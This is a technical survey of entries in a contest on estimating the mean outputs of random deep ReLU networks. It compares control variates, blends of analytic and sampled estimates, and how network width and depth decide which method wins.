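This is never worse than plain Monte Carlo, and it is better whenever ρ² > r. The measured gain of 1.11 at layer 8 implies that ρ² is about 0.73, so reusing the inputs would raise the gain to about 1.3. The biased analytic centre would still be clearly better at this sample size.

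Multilevel methods replace the partial pass with a cheap imitation g of the whole network f. They rely on the identity

E[f] = E[g] + E[f − g],

estimating the first term from many cheap runs and the second from a few runs of both networks on the same inputs. This only pays if f − g has a small variance. Submission 326024's author built g by approximating each weight matrix with one of low rank, which is cheaper to multiply by. After one layer, the correlation between the two networks was between 0.4 and 0.9, depending on the rank, but at the output it was only 0.06 to 0.21. The method was worse than plain Monte Carlo at every rank. This is not surprising, since random matrices have no small set of dominant directions for a low-rank approximation to keep.

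### The best strength when the centre is biased

An inaccurate centre can still be useful if the program subtracts only part of the correction. In *Bias–Variance Tradeoff Across Control Layers*, Liston calculates how much to subtract when the control comes from an intermediate layer.

Let e be the sampling error of the output. Let t be the sampling error of the control layer after it has been carried forward to the output, and d the error of the analytic centre carried forward in the same way. The program can observe only the difference t − d. If it subtracts a fraction γ of this, the error that remains is

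e − γt + γd.

Over repeated batches, e and t average to zero, while d stays the same. The mean squared error is therefore

V − 2γS + γ²(C + D),

where V is the mean of e², S the mean of et, C the mean of t², and D = d². The best strength is

γ* = S/(C + D),

which leaves an error of V − S²/(C + D). If the centre is exact, D is zero and this is the usual (1 − ρ²)V. If it is not, the reduction shrinks by the factor C/(C + D). For example, a centre whose squared error equals the layer's sampling variance loses half of the benefit. Lam and Wang give the same coefficient for a single control with a fixed error in its mean.

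V, S and C all fall in proportion to 1/N, but D does not. As the program uses more inputs, the best strength shrinks and the control helps less, so a centre that is good enough for 6,000 inputs may be nearly useless for 60,000.

### Submission 327723

Liston's entry, submission 327723, puts its main control at layer 22, much later than submission 326024 does. It computes an analytic centre a₂₂ for the means of that layer, using cumulants up to layer 18 and a less compute-intensive Gaussian approximation after that. It then runs between 6,000 and 8,600 mirrored and whitened inputs through all 32 layers, records the average activations h̄₂₂ and h̄₃₂, and uses the difference h̄₂₂ − a₂₂ as the control.

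To carry this difference forward, the program multiplies it by the weight matrix of each later layer and then scales each entry by the fraction of inputs for which that neuron was active. That fraction is the average slope of the neuron's ReLU. If T stands for all ten of these steps, the estimate is

h̄₃₂ − 0.6 T(h̄₂₂ − a₂₂).

The choice of such a late layer came from an experiment on 30 networks. Liston moved the control to different depths and compared the ordinary analytic centre with a nearly exact one, estimated from a sample far too large for a contest entry.

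| Control layer | Raw error, no control | Analytic centre | Nearly exact centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.928×10⁻⁶ | 1.785×10⁻⁶ | 1.565×10⁻⁶ |
| 18 | 1.928×10⁻⁶ | 1.845×10⁻⁶ | 1.359×10⁻⁶ |
| 24 | 1.928×10⁻⁶ | 1.896×10⁻⁶ | 1.056×10⁻⁶ |

The reduction in error grew from 19 per cent at layer 13 to 45 per cent at layer 24 with a nearly exact centre, but shrank from 7 per cent to less than 2 per cent with the analytic centre. The late layers clearly contain the information, but the analytic centre is too inaccurate to extract it.

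The gain at layer 13 is small compared with the factor of 2.39 for submission 326024's early control, even though Liston's centre was nearly exact. This is probably because Liston's inputs were already mirrored and whitened, which removes much of the error detectable at an early layer. The same overlap between input selection and the control appears in submission 326024, where a better spread of inputs brought almost no further gain once the control was in place.

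### Learning a better centre

In response, Liston trained a small recurrent network, with 51,842 parameters, to predict the error of the analytic centre. It processes the layers in order and propagates its predictions through the weights. The final stages of training used 3,200 random networks of the contest's shape. For each one, Liston had estimated the true layer means from 320,000 forward passes. The trained model is part of the submission and needs no further training on the test networks.

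For every neuron, the model receives nine numbers from the analytic pass and five that compare the shape of the sampled activations, such as their variance and skewness, with the analytic prediction. It does not receive the difference between the sampled and analytic means. *Phase 1 Write Up*, Liston's forum post, explains that a model that copied this difference would presumably erase the signal that the control is meant to use. The corrected centre would be the sample mean, and subtracting it would leave nothing to carry forward.

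On 20 networks, the learned correction reduced the raw error by 17.2 per cent with 30,000 inputs and by 19.1 per cent with 60,000. Both versions kept the control and used the best strength Liston tried. The test used a simplified, later version of the estimator, so these percentages do not measure how much the correction contributed to the graded result.

Since the error is exactly quadratic in the strength γ, Liston's results at a few strengths determine the signal S and the penalty C + D in the formula above. The table gives both, along with the lowest error achievable at any strength. All values except the strengths are in units of 10⁻⁷.

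| Inputs | Centre | Signal | Penalty | Best strength | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | analytic | 5.06 | 53.5 | 0.09 | 5.48 |
| 30,000 | learned | 2.80 | 5.5 | 0.51 | 4.53 |
| 60,000 | analytic | 2.38 | 49.1 | 0.05 | 3.06 |
| 60,000 | learned | 1.83 | 5.4 | 0.34 | 2.55 |

Without the control, the errors were 5.96 and 3.18. As the theory predicts, doubling the number of inputs with the analytic centre roughly halves the signal but hardly changes the penalty, which is mostly the centre's fixed error. The learned correction cuts the penalty to about a tenth. With each centre at its best strength, the corrected centre has an advantage of about 17 per cent over the analytic one at either sample size.

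But the learned correction also reduces the signal, by 45 per cent with 30,000 inputs. A correction that depended only on the weights would leave the signal unchanged on average, because the output's sampling error averages to zero. The model's five sample statistics, however, come from the same batch as the control, so the model can reproduce part of that batch's random error. Twenty networks are too few to measure the effect precisely from this table.

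Liston tested for the leak directly, with eight independent batches on each of 48 networks. The noise in the learned correction had a correlation of 0.885 with the sampling error of layer 22. The control explained 66.9 per cent of the variance of the output's sampling error before the correction, but only 42.5 per cent after it. Replacing the correction with its average over the eight batches, which removes most of the noise, lowered the error by a further 22.6 per cent. A contest entry could not compute this average within its budget. It could compute the five statistics on a separate batch, but that would take extra passes.

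Submission 326024's author had also tried and failed to learn better centres for layers 8, 12 and 16. On 32 new networks, a flexible model did no better than a simple linear one, and both did worse than the correction already in use. Liston's model may have had an advantage because it could use statistics from the sample and because an earlier version had been trained on 15,000 networks.

Physicists have run into a similar problem with learned controls. Bedaque and Oh (2024), in *Leveraging neural control variates for enhanced precision in lattice field theory*, train a neural network to act as the control itself, in a form that guarantees a mean of exactly zero. For Gaussian inputs, their construction would be

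f(x) = Σ (∂gᵢ/∂xᵢ − xᵢgᵢ(x)),

where the functions gᵢ are the network's outputs. By the same integration by parts as before, f has mean zero for any reasonably well-behaved g, so there is no centre to get wrong. The network trains by minimising the average square of the target quantity minus f. With few samples it can overfit, matching f to the target on every one of them, and the corrected average is then close to zero whatever the true answer. Bedaque and Oh largely avoid this by also subtracting a constant that they adjust during training.

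With 2,000 samples in total, their method cut the statistical error about twentyfold for the quantities it was trained on. But sampling the simple theory they studied takes so little compute that drawing more samples would have taken less than the training did. *Control variates with neural networks* (Oh, 2025) extends the approach to gauge theories, the kind that describes the strong nuclear force, where sampling can take far more compute. Forward passes through the contest's networks also take little compute, and each test network would need its own control variate, so training one from scratch would probably take more compute than it saved. Liston's model avoids this problem because it is trained once, before the contest program runs.

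### What the controls achieved in the contest

On the public test networks, submission 327723 had a raw error of 1.218×10⁻⁶ and used 10.95 per cent of the budget, for an adjusted score of 1.334×10⁻⁷. This is nearly five times better than the plain Monte Carlo reference. (Liston's forum post also mentions a leaderboard score of 8.62×10⁻⁸ from another entry, but disowns it because it benefited from an error in the operation counter.)

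It is unclear how much of this is due to the layer-22 control, since Liston did not test the final program without it. Replacing an earlier, shallower control with this one and its learned centre lowered the raw error by 22.5 per cent. But the extra analytic work raised the share of the budget used from 10.0 to 12.7 per cent, so the adjusted score improved by only 1.3 per cent. An earlier attempt to improve a layer-8 centre lowered the raw error by 29.5 per cent, but the added computation made the score 16.6 per cent worse, and Liston withdrew the change.

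Team Puffi measured the effect of a control more cleanly. Its submission 327950 evaluates the 129 Kerdock bases and adds a control at layer 9, with an analytic centre that includes 90 coefficients fitted in advance. On 50 networks, switching off only the correction raised the error from 2.56×10⁻⁷ to 3.11×10⁻⁷, so the control reduced the error by 17.6 per cent (95 per cent interval 7.8 to 26.3 per cent). It reduced the error on 34 networks and increased it on the other 16. Team Puffi had already used these networks during development, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

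The three entries reflect quite different choices. The last column of the table shows the raw error multiplied by the number of passes, which is 0.0405 for plain Monte Carlo.

| Entry | Control layer | Strength | Passes | Raw error | Error × passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submission 326024 | 6 | 0.8 | 6,000 | 2.57×10⁻⁶ | 0.015 |
| Liston | 22 | 0.6 | 6,000–8,600 | 1.22×10⁻⁶ | 0.007–0.010 |
| Team Puffi | 9 | 0.75 | 66,048 | 1.89×10⁻⁷ | 0.013 |

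Liston's entry makes the best use of each pass, though whitening and several smaller controls also contribute to this. Team Puffi runs about ten times as many passes, so its sampling error is much smaller and an inaccurate centre does more harm. This favours an earlier layer, where the centre is more reliable.

Another difficulty is that Team Puffi uses evenly spread points but estimates how layer 9 affects the output by regression across individual inputs, the standard method for random samples. Hickernell, Lemieux and Owen (2005), in *Control Variates for Quasi-Monte Carlo*, warn that the best coefficient for quasi-Monte Carlo points is generally different, and that the standard formula can make the estimate worse. Quasi-Monte Carlo points already average the smoother parts of a function very accurately, so the control only has to predict the error in the rest, whereas the regression fits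 the whole function. Team Puffi's Kerdock directions also average the smoother parts very accurately, so the warning seems to apply to them. Team Puffi does not report a comparison with coefficients fitted to the remaining error.

### Controls that failed

Other contestants found controls almost useless. One forum post lists 69 ideas that its author's language models tried and rejected, including a family of controls whose true means the program could calculate. These included the third and fourth moments of activations, the fraction of inputs for which a neuron is active, and the lengths of the inputs. The models also tested the eight main patterns in how the sampled values deviated from their expected values.

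Together these controls had an R² of 0.0049, so even with the best coefficients they would have removed only half a per cent of the variance. A more generous version of the test gave a negative R² under cross-validation, so the fitted controls made predictions on new data worse. By the post's estimate, a method would need to explain about 40 per cent of the variance to matter at the top of the leaderboard. A language model wrote this part of the post, which includes a warning that its figures are unverified until someone recomputes them from the published data.

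The result is still plausible. *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* describes a similar failure by another contestant, who tried one linear control based on the network's average slopes and another based on covariances. The first helped by a factor of at most 1.2, and the second did not help. Neither contestant reported testing the activations of a middle or late layer against an analytic centre.

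These failures are compatible with Liston's 45 per cent because the controls came from different places. In a random network, exact means are easy to calculate only for the input and the first layer, and a good sampler has already removed most of the error that those means could help correct. The sampler in the forum post, for instance, adjusted the first layer's activations to match their known covariance before any controls were applied. In a mirrored batch, every first-layer neuron is active for exactly half of the inputs, so the active fraction has no error to correct. Similarly, in Liston's own results, setting the first layer's means to their exact values after whitening improved the score by only 1.1 per cent.

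Liston's late control can explain so much more because it includes the sampling error from 24 layers, and a correction at the input can't remove most of that error. But the late control can only do this if its centre is nearly exact.

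## Averaging and joining analytic and sampled estimates

A program can also combine an analytic estimate and a sampled one without a separate control variate. The simplest way is a weighted average, which needs no regression and no centres for the intermediate layers. Another kind of hybrid runs samples through most of the layers and calculates the rest analytically. The contestant who opened the forum thread *Phase 1 post-mortem* saw little hope of quickly improving ARC's method at depth 32, went straight to a hybrid in Phase 1, and thinks several others did the same.

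### The error of a weighted average

Let A be the mean squared error of the analytic estimate and S that of the sampled one. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, meaning the average product of the two errors divided by √(AS). If the analytic estimate gets weight w and the sampled one 1 − w, the error of the average is w times the first error plus 1 − w times the second. Squaring this and averaging gives

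w²A + (1 − w)²S + 2w(1 − w)ρ√(AS).

This is a parabola in w. Setting its slope to zero gives the best weight,

w* = (S − ρ√(AS))/(A + S − 2ρ√(AS)),

and the error there is

AS(1 − ρ²)/(A + S − 2ρ√(AS)).

Suppose the analytic estimate has mean squared error A, the sampled estimate has a larger mean squared error S, and their errors have correlation ρ. Moving a small weight ε from the analytic estimate to the sampled one changes the mean squared error of the average by about −2ε(A − ρ√(AS)). The sampled estimate's own error adds only ε²S, which is much smaller. Giving the worse estimate a small weight therefore helps whenever ρ is below √(A/S). If S is four times A, it helps whenever ρ is below 0.5.

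With an unbiased sampler, the error correlation ρ is zero on average. The analytic error is fixed for a given network and the sampling error averages to zero over repeated batches, so the product of the two errors also averages to zero. Two analytic estimators that make the same Gaussian approximation would probably have strongly correlated errors, so averaging them would reduce the error much less than averaging an analytic estimate with a sampled one.

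When ρ is zero, the lowest error is AS/(A + S). Write S as v′/N, where v′ is the variance per sample of whatever sampler the program uses. The lowest error becomes

v′/(N + v′/A).

The analytic estimate is worth v′/A extra samples, however many the program has already drawn, so its contribution is large when the sample is small and becomes negligible as the sample grows.

### Submission 328274

*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a Phase 2 entry of this kind, on networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep. The entry gives covariance propagation a weight of 0.75 and a whitened antithetic sample of 4,038 inputs a weight of 0.25. On 100 public networks, the adjusted score was 4.05×10⁻⁷ for covariance propagation alone, 10.74×10⁻⁷ for sampling alone and 3.04×10⁻⁷ for the blend. The blend's error was therefore 24.9 per cent lower than that of covariance propagation, even though sampling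 alone had 2.65 times the error of covariance propagation.

The measured correlation was 0.0382, far below the threshold √(A/S), which is 0.61 here. These numbers are enough to reproduce the best weight. In units of 10⁻⁷, ρ√(AS) is 0.0382 × √(4.05 × 10.74) = 0.25, so

w* = (10.74 − 0.25)/(4.05 + 10.74 − 0.50) = 0.734,

and the formula for the lowest error gives 3.04. A search over weights found its minimum at 0.735.

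The contestant fixed the weight at 0.75 before seeing the full results, which made the result only 0.1 per cent worse than the best single weight would have. Any weight between 0.47 and 1 would have beaten covariance propagation alone, because the parabola is symmetric about its minimum. Choosing the best weight separately for each network, with knowledge of the true means, would have improved the result by only another 1.7 per cent.

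The blend's graded score was 3.00×10⁻⁷, close to the local result. An early test on the first eight networks overestimated the gain at 32 per cent.

The write-up reports the low correlation as a measured fact but labels its explanation, that one method's error is mainly bias and the other's mainly noise, as unvalidated. This is more cautious than necessary. Whitening introduces only a small bias, so the correlation should be close to zero for any accurate whitened sampler and any analytic estimate computed without it. The measured correlation of 0.038 may well be due to chance, because each network had only one batch and neurons in the same network share much of their sampling error. If the correlation had been exactly zero, the best blend would have gained 27 per cent.

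### Is the gain worth its compute?

The blend used 9.3 per cent of the compute budget, about four times the 2.4 per cent used by covariance propagation alone. The 24.9 per cent gain does not account for this difference, because the contest's score does not penalize compute use below 10 per cent of the budget. The last column of this table shows what the scores would be without that threshold.

| Method | Raw error | Budget used | Error × share of budget |
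|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance propagation | 4.05×10⁻⁶ | 2.4% | 0.95×10⁻⁷ |
| Whitened antithetic sampling | 1.07×10⁻⁵ | about 7.0% | 7.5×10⁻⁷ |
| Blend | 3.04×10⁻⁶ | 9.3% | 2.8×10⁻⁷ |

On that measure the blend is three times worse than covariance propagation. The comparison is a little harsh on the blend, because covariance propagation is deterministic and can't use more compute. Using more would require a more elaborate analytic method, and at this width such methods do far better. *Everything we tried* (504aldo, September 2026) reported an estimator that carries third cumulants and part of the fourth. It used 25 per cent of the budget, 2.7 times as much compute as the blend, and its raw error on the public leaderboard was 2.13×10⁻⁸, about 140 times smaller than the blend's.

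The blend looks much better when compared with sampling alone. Its whitened sampler has a v′ of about 0.043, so covariance propagation is worth v′/A, or roughly 10,700 samples, but takes only as much compute as 1,540 ordinary passes. Reaching the blend's error by sampling alone would take about 14,000 passes, more than a fifth of the budget. The entry therefore shows that an analytic estimate that takes little compute is a good addition to a small sample, though not that sampling is a good way to improve an analytic estimate.

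### When the analytic estimate is the weaker one

The same average helped less in Phase 1, where the sampler was more accurate than the analytic estimator. *The Compendium* (trim_qewas, 2026) describes submission 326725, which blends a Gaussian analytic estimator with a whitened sample on the networks of width 256 and depth 32. The analytic part alone had a raw error of 2.34×10⁻⁵, twelve times the sampler's 1.92×10⁻⁶. If the errors are uncorrelated, the formula gives an error of 1.78×10⁻⁶ for the best blend. The submitted blend had an error of 1.81×10⁻⁶, 6 per cent lower than sampling alone.

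When one estimate dominates a blend, improving the other barely improves the blend. Under the same formula, halving the analytic part's typical error, which divides its mean squared error by four, would improve this blend by a factor of only 1.23. Cutting that typical error eightfold would improve it by a factor of 5.8. trim_qewas did not notice this for about 90 working sessions and so discarded analytic ideas whose benefit the blended score had hidden. It is better to judge an analytic component by its own error.

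Using different weights for different networks did not help here either. The ideal weights would have improved the score by 2.9 per cent, but weights predicted from observable quantities made it about 3 per cent worse. The obvious predictor, the average variance of the network's outputs, has similar correlations with the sampler's error (0.59) and the analytic error (0.62), so it almost cancels out of the ratio of the two errors, on which the best weight depends.

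A plain average also uses the analytic calculation only after its errors have built up over all 32 layers, while a control variate at an earlier layer uses it before then.

### Sampling 31 layers and calculating the last

Submission 317660, the entry behind *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation*, was also for Phase 1 but joins the analytic and sampling methods inside the network.

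1. It generates about 5,500 inputs from a lattice, a quasi-Monte Carlo set in which coordinate j of point i is the fractional part of iaⱼ + sⱼ. The numbers aⱼ are fixed, and the random shifts sⱼ make the average unbiased.
2. It runs these inputs through the first 31 layers and records the mean vector and covariance matrix of the activations.
3. It also calculates both by covariance propagation and moves the sampled values slightly towards the calculated ones, by 5 per cent for the means and 10 per cent for the covariances. Statisticians call this shrinkage.
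4. It multiplies the result by the last weight matrix and calculates the mean after the final ReLU from a formula.
5. It adds a correction that it learned beforehand from 200 other random networks.

The formula in step 4 is the Gaussian one with the third-cumulant correction from cumulant propagation and a further term for the fourth cumulant κ₄. For a pre-activation with mean m, standard deviation σ and α = m/σ, the further term is

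(α² − 1)φ(α)κ₄/(24σ³).

The third cumulant measures skewness and the fourth measures kurtosis, the heaviness of the tails.

Calculating the last layer lowers the variance because it uses information about the shape of the distribution. If a neuron's pre-activation is Gaussian with a mean two standard deviations below zero, the neuron fires on one input in 44, so a direct average of its output depends on few samples. An estimate from the sample mean and variance uses all the samples, and its variance is about a third as large. But the reduction is only 3 per cent when the pre-activation's mean is zero, and there is none when the neuron is always on. In Stewart and Xie's entry, neurons that were on accounted for three quarters of the error, so there is little to gain from calculating the last layer.

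The pre-activations are also far from Gaussian at this depth, with a typical skewness of 0.455. In a test on one network, the skewness term removed 78 per cent of the resulting error in the last layer, and both terms together removed 98 per cent. The program measures the two cumulants from its samples, which capture the effect of third cumulants that involve different neurons without extra computation. Nearly all of the skewness comes from these, so an earlier version that analytically carried only each neuron's own third cumulant through the layers lost about 98 per cent of it.

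The team recorded the raw error on 100 public networks as it added each part.

| Change | Raw error |
|---|---|
| Random inputs, calculated last layer, covariance shrinkage | 9.88×10⁻⁶ |
| Shrinkage of the means | 8.37×10⁻⁶ |
| Lattice instead of random inputs | 6.65×10⁻⁶ |
| Skewness term | 6.12×10⁻⁶ |
| Learned correction, from 48 networks | 4.99×10⁻⁶ |
| Learned correction, from 200 networks | 4.73×10⁻⁶ |
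| Kurtosis term and retuned settings | 4.54×10⁻⁶ |
| More terms in the correction, slightly more compute | 4.21×10⁻⁶ |

The final error is unimpressive for such an elaborate program. The plain whitened antithetic sampler in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* had an error of 4.18×10⁻⁶ with 5,000 passes, also on 100 public networks. The team behind 317660 had rejected antithetic pairs because they made the sampled covariance less accurate, but whitening would have corrected the covariance at the input.

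The order of the two methods matters. trim_qewas tried the reverse. It calculated a mean and covariance for layer 24 analytically, drew random vectors from the Gaussian with those moments, and ran them through the last eight layers. Each sample takes a quarter of the compute, and the test used four times as many samples, but the result was still about 15 times worse. Every sample starts from the same wrong distribution, so drawing more of them cannot remove the resulting error.

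### How much of the error is bias?

*A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* concludes that bias dominates this entry's error. The team fitted the errors at two sample counts, assuming that sampling error falls as 1/N, and found that bias makes up 59 per cent of the error. The team argues that the true share is higher, because quasi-Monte Carlo error falls faster than that. If it falls as N⁻ᵖ, the share is 68 per cent with p = 1.5 and 73 per cent with p = 2.

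The lattice had a lower error than random inputs at one sample count, but this does not show that its error falls faster as the count grows. In 256 dimensions, its error could also fall more slowly over this range. With p = 0.5, the bias estimated from the same two measurements would be only 31 per cent.

The shrinkage results in the same write-up also suggest less bias. Moving the sampled means 10 per cent of the way towards fixed values multiplies their variance by 0.81, so it can remove at most 19 per cent of the sampling error. It lowered the total error by 15 per cent. Unless the biases of the two methods cancelled, at least 80 per cent of the error at that stage was sampling variance and at most 2×10⁻⁶ was bias. The shrinkage itself added a little under 1×10⁻⁶ to that bias. But the team's fit to the next version, which used the lattice, gave a bias share of 86 per cent, or 5.7×10⁻⁶.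 Switching to the lattice should not have doubled the bias. It seems more likely that the lattice's error barely fell between the two sample counts, and that this appeared as bias in the fit.

This matters because the team stopped trying to reduce the variance and spent the second half of its work on bias.

### When shrinkage helps

Shrinking the means towards an analytic value is also a weighted average, so the earlier formula should predict its effect. Before mean shrinkage, submission 317660 had an error of 9.88×10⁻⁶. Covariance propagation alone has an error of 8.37×10⁻⁵ on these networks. If the submission's error is all sampling variance and the two methods' errors are uncorrelated, the best weight on the analytic value is 9.88/(9.88 + 83.7), or 11 per cent, and any weight above 21 per cent gives a larger error than no shrinkage.

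The team's measurements fit the formula well. At 10 per cent it predicts an error of 8.8×10⁻⁶, and the team measured 8.4×10⁻⁶. At 40 per cent it predicts 1.7×10⁻⁵, and the team measured 1.57×10⁻⁵, well above the error without shrinkage. The lattice later reduced the sampling error, which lowers the best analytic weight. The team settled on 5 per cent.

A small weight is safe only if the program applies it once. The team also tried moving the samples' mean towards the analytic mean after every ReLU. The error rose to 3.1×10⁻⁵ with a shift of 5 per cent per layer, and to 7.3×10⁻⁵ with 20 per cent. After 32 layers, a shift of 5 per cent per layer leaves a sampled deviation from the first layer with a weight of 0.95³², or 19 per cent. At 20 per cent per layer almost nothing of that deviation is left, and the error is close to that of covariance propagation alone.

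A small weight also limits how much a better analytic calculation can contribute. Using the full series for the covariance between two neurons, instead of its first term alone, lowered the error of covariance propagation by 6.5 per cent on 100 networks, but lowered the error of the hybrid by only 0.4 per cent. An earlier test on five networks had wrongly suggested that the extra terms made the estimates worse. For submission 328274, the developer tried adding the second term but dropped it after it raised the error by 1.2 per cent on a single network of the Phase 2 shape. This is weak evidence, and the covariance part has a weight of 75 per cent in that blend, so any real improvement to it would have noticeably lowered the blend's error.

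### Hybrids in the second phase

No contestant appears to have published a stronger blend since submission 328274 in August. One may still exist, because contestants with good scores have had little reason to publish, and AIcrowd accepts submissions until 17 October 2026 and write-ups until a week later. But the formula for the average makes a stronger blend unlikely among the leading entries.

A whitened sampler with v′ of about 0.043 would need about two million samples to match the analytic estimate's raw error of 2.13×10⁻⁸ in 504aldo's report. The full Phase 2 budget allows about 65,000. Averaging that many with the analytic estimate would therefore lower its error by only 3 per cent and take four times the compute the estimator uses now. 504aldo judges sampling worth including at most as an add-on within the compute that the score doesn't penalize, and an estimator that already uses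 a quarter of the budget has none of that compute left.

More refined hybrids face a similar obstacle. The same report estimates that a control-variate hybrid would need to reduce the sampling variance by a factor of 33 to 300 to be useful alongside the third-cumulant estimator, but the best achievable reduction was a factor of 1.5. Corrections learned from the network's computed statistics gained about 1 per cent, because no quantity that was quick to compute correlated with the remaining error.

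The top entries in September had raw errors of 1.7 to 2.0×10⁻⁸ and used 15 to 16 per cent of the budget. Their methods are still unknown. If they had spent all that compute on whitened samples, the sampling error would have been about 4×10⁻⁶, about two hundred times the error they achieved. So their accuracy almost certainly comes from an analytic calculation, even if some also draw samples.

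## How width and depth decide which method wins

Sampling did best in the contest's first phase, which used networks 256 wide and 32 deep. The most accurate published method from the second phase, which used networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, is analytic. Analytic estimates become more accurate as a network gets wider and less accurate as it gets deeper. Width affects sampled estimates much less, and depth improves them.

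### Errors that build up from layer to layer

The Gaussian assumption in covariance propagation causes an error of order 1/n at each layer, and every layer inherits the errors of the layers before it. If L contributions of that size add up, the total is of order L/n and its square of order (L/n)². Wu and colleagues conjecture a bound of this form for every maximum order K. In units of the variance of a single forward pass, they expect the mean squared error to be at most

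c_K(L/n)ᴷ,

where c_K depends only on K. The conjecture rests on a heuristic analysis, not a proof. In their tests at width 256, with up to 12 hidden layers, the error roughly followed Lᴷ once L was large. Team Puffi found similar growth in deeper networks: *A technique census of Phase 1* gives the measured exponents as 2.69 for K = 3 and 4.13 for K = 4.

The effect of width is just as visible at depth 32. At that depth, trim_qewas measured a Gaussian estimator's typical error as 8.45 per cent of the size of the outputs at width 32 and 0.96 per cent at width 256. The eightfold increase in width cut the error about ninefold, close to the predicted 1/n scaling.

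Depth also weakens the case for assuming a Gaussian. That assumption relies on the central limit theorem, which needs many roughly independent terms. trim_qewas found that the activations effectively vary in about 166 independent directions near the input, but in fewer than three near the output. A pre-activation near the output therefore behaves like a sum of about three independent terms, even though it adds up 256. To confirm that dependence between neurons caused the departure from a Gaussian, trim_qewas shuffled each neuron's values among the inputs, which preserves each neuron's distribution but breaks the links between neurons. The excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian, fell from 0.395 to 0.014.

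The same loss of variety makes sampling easier. After many layers, any two inputs give nearly the same output, so an accurate average takes fewer samples. The variance per sample is about 0.18 at depth 8 and 0.04 at depth 32, so with the same number of passes, the squared error at depth 32 is less than a quarter of that at depth 8.

trim_qewas disputes how fast the analytic error grows. In those experiments the typical error rose only as L^0.28, and a law of the form (L/n)ᴷ was wrong by a factor of 58 at depth 32. Much of this disagreement may come from the units. trim_qewas measures error relative to the size of the mean outputs, whereas Wu and colleagues divide by the output variance. That variance falls from about 0.5 at depth 2, according to the infinite-width formula, to 0.04 at depth 32. A squared error that stayed constant in trim_qewas's units would therefore grow about twelvefold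 in theirs.

### Depth and width at equal compute

The conjectured bound leaves out the cost of the calculation. Covariance propagation takes as much compute as a fixed multiple of n forward passes, whatever the depth. A plain sampler with that many passes has a squared error of order 1/n, in units of the output variance. The analytic error is of order (L/n)², so the ratio of the analytic error to the sampled one grows as

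(L/n)² × n = L²/n.

For the factorized algorithm with K = 3, the compute grows as L²n³, because the factorized form needs more terms as the network gets deeper. That is equivalent to a multiple of Ln passes, and the ratio grows as

(L/n)³ × Ln = L⁴/n².

With K = 4 it grows as L⁵/n². Higher orders are therefore more sensitive to depth, but they give smaller errors in networks that are wide enough.

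Wu and colleagues' results at width 256 fit this pattern. Their factorized algorithms beat plain Monte Carlo by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. Doubling the depth should reduce the advantage by a factor of 16 at K = 3 and 32 at K = 4, and the measured reduction from two to four layers was a factor of between 10 and 100. With eight hidden layers, the algorithms began to lose to plain Monte Carlo once K reached 4.

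The next table applies the formulas to the three relevant shapes. The last two columns omit unknown constants, so their values can be compared only within a column. Lower values favour the analytic estimator.

| Networks | Width × depth | L/n | L²/n (K = 2) | L⁴/n² (K = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's four-layer test | 256 × 4 | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/256 |
| Phase 1 | 256 × 32 | 1/8 | 4 | 16 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 × 16 | 1/64 | 1/4 | 1/16 |

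Phase 2 has the same L/n as ARC's four-layer test, and Phase 1 has an L/n eight times higher. But equal L/n does not mean an equal advantage over sampling. If the conjecture is right, the Phase 2 networks are 4 times less favourable than the four-layer ones for covariance propagation, and 16 times less favourable for the third-order method. They are still more favourable than the Phase 1 networks, by a factor of 16 for covariance propagation and 256 for the third-order method.

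Wu and colleagues do not know whether any method that avoids sampling can match sampling as depth increases without limit. They believe an algorithm exists whose error does not grow with depth, but they have not found one.

### The first phase

*Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, the write-up of submission 324497, reports a raw error of 8.37×10⁻⁵ for covariance propagation on the Phase 1 networks, compared with 1.17×10⁻⁵ for 5,000 plain random samples.

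The analytic approach remained less accurate than sampling even with higher-order cumulants. Team Puffi built an estimator that carries third cumulants and reconstructs the fourth-order ones at each layer from at most four patterns in the covariance. According to the census, its error on 30 new networks was 2.7×10⁻⁶, which was 77 per cent below that of the factorized algorithm with K = 3 and 48 per cent below that with K = 4, which would have needed about a hundred times the contest's budget. Team Puffi's estimator used half the budget, and a plain sampler given the same amount has an error of about 1.3×10⁻⁶. The Kerdock design did about eight times better than Team Puffi's estimator on the same networks.

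The same figures imply an error of about 1.2×10⁻⁵ for K = 3, roughly 18 times that of a plain sampler with the full budget.

### What perfect formulas could gain

Replacing the approximations inside covariance propagation with better ones has helped little. Submission 324497 tested three more accurate formulas for the covariance between two neurons after the ReLU, one of them exact for Gaussian pre-activations. None improved the result, and the exact formula did worst. The submission's explanation is that the crude formula's error partly cancels the error of the Gaussian assumption. Another team gained only 6.5 per cent, as described in the previous section.

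A more systematic test is to give an estimator the true value of one internal quantity and measure how much the final error falls. If it falls only slightly, there seems to be no point in looking for better ways to calculate that quantity. *Measuring the Ceiling of a Method Class* (trim_qewas, 2026) presents this as a way to rule out a whole family of methods without building any of them, and each test took about fifteen minutes.

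The base estimator was a tuned version of covariance propagation with a raw error of 2.34×10⁻⁵ on networks of the Phase 1 shape. trim_qewas's own table gives some gains in typical error and others in squared error. The table here gives them all in squared error.

| Replaced by its true value | Factor by which the squared error fell |
|---|---|
| Gaussian covariance formula (exact integration) | 1.00 |
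| Covariances between different neurons | 1.15 |
| Variances | 0.12 |
| All covariances and variances | 1.10 |
| The error added at each layer | 1.42 |
| All means, covariances and variances | 31 |

The fifth row corrects each layer for the error it would make if its inputs were exact. Even this perfect correction leaves most of the error, because the inputs are no longer exact after the first few layers. A single layer's error, measured with exact inputs, was about 0.15 per cent of the output size. The accumulated error was only three to four times that, so the errors of the 32 layers partly cancel.

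Only the last row offers a large gain. With exact means and covariances at every layer, the remaining error is 7.6×10⁻⁷, which comes from applying the Gaussian formula once, at the end. According to the census, the contestant keenanpepper, who trained a network to do the propagation, got 8.1×10⁻⁷ in a similar test. Both errors are slightly larger than the 6.5×10⁻⁷ of a plain sampler that uses the whole budget. So in Phase 1, better means and covariances could not have made a Gaussian method more accurate than that sampler unless the final formula also changed. The Gaussian method would use much less compute, though, since trim_qewas's analytic calculation takes 0.6 per cent of the budget.

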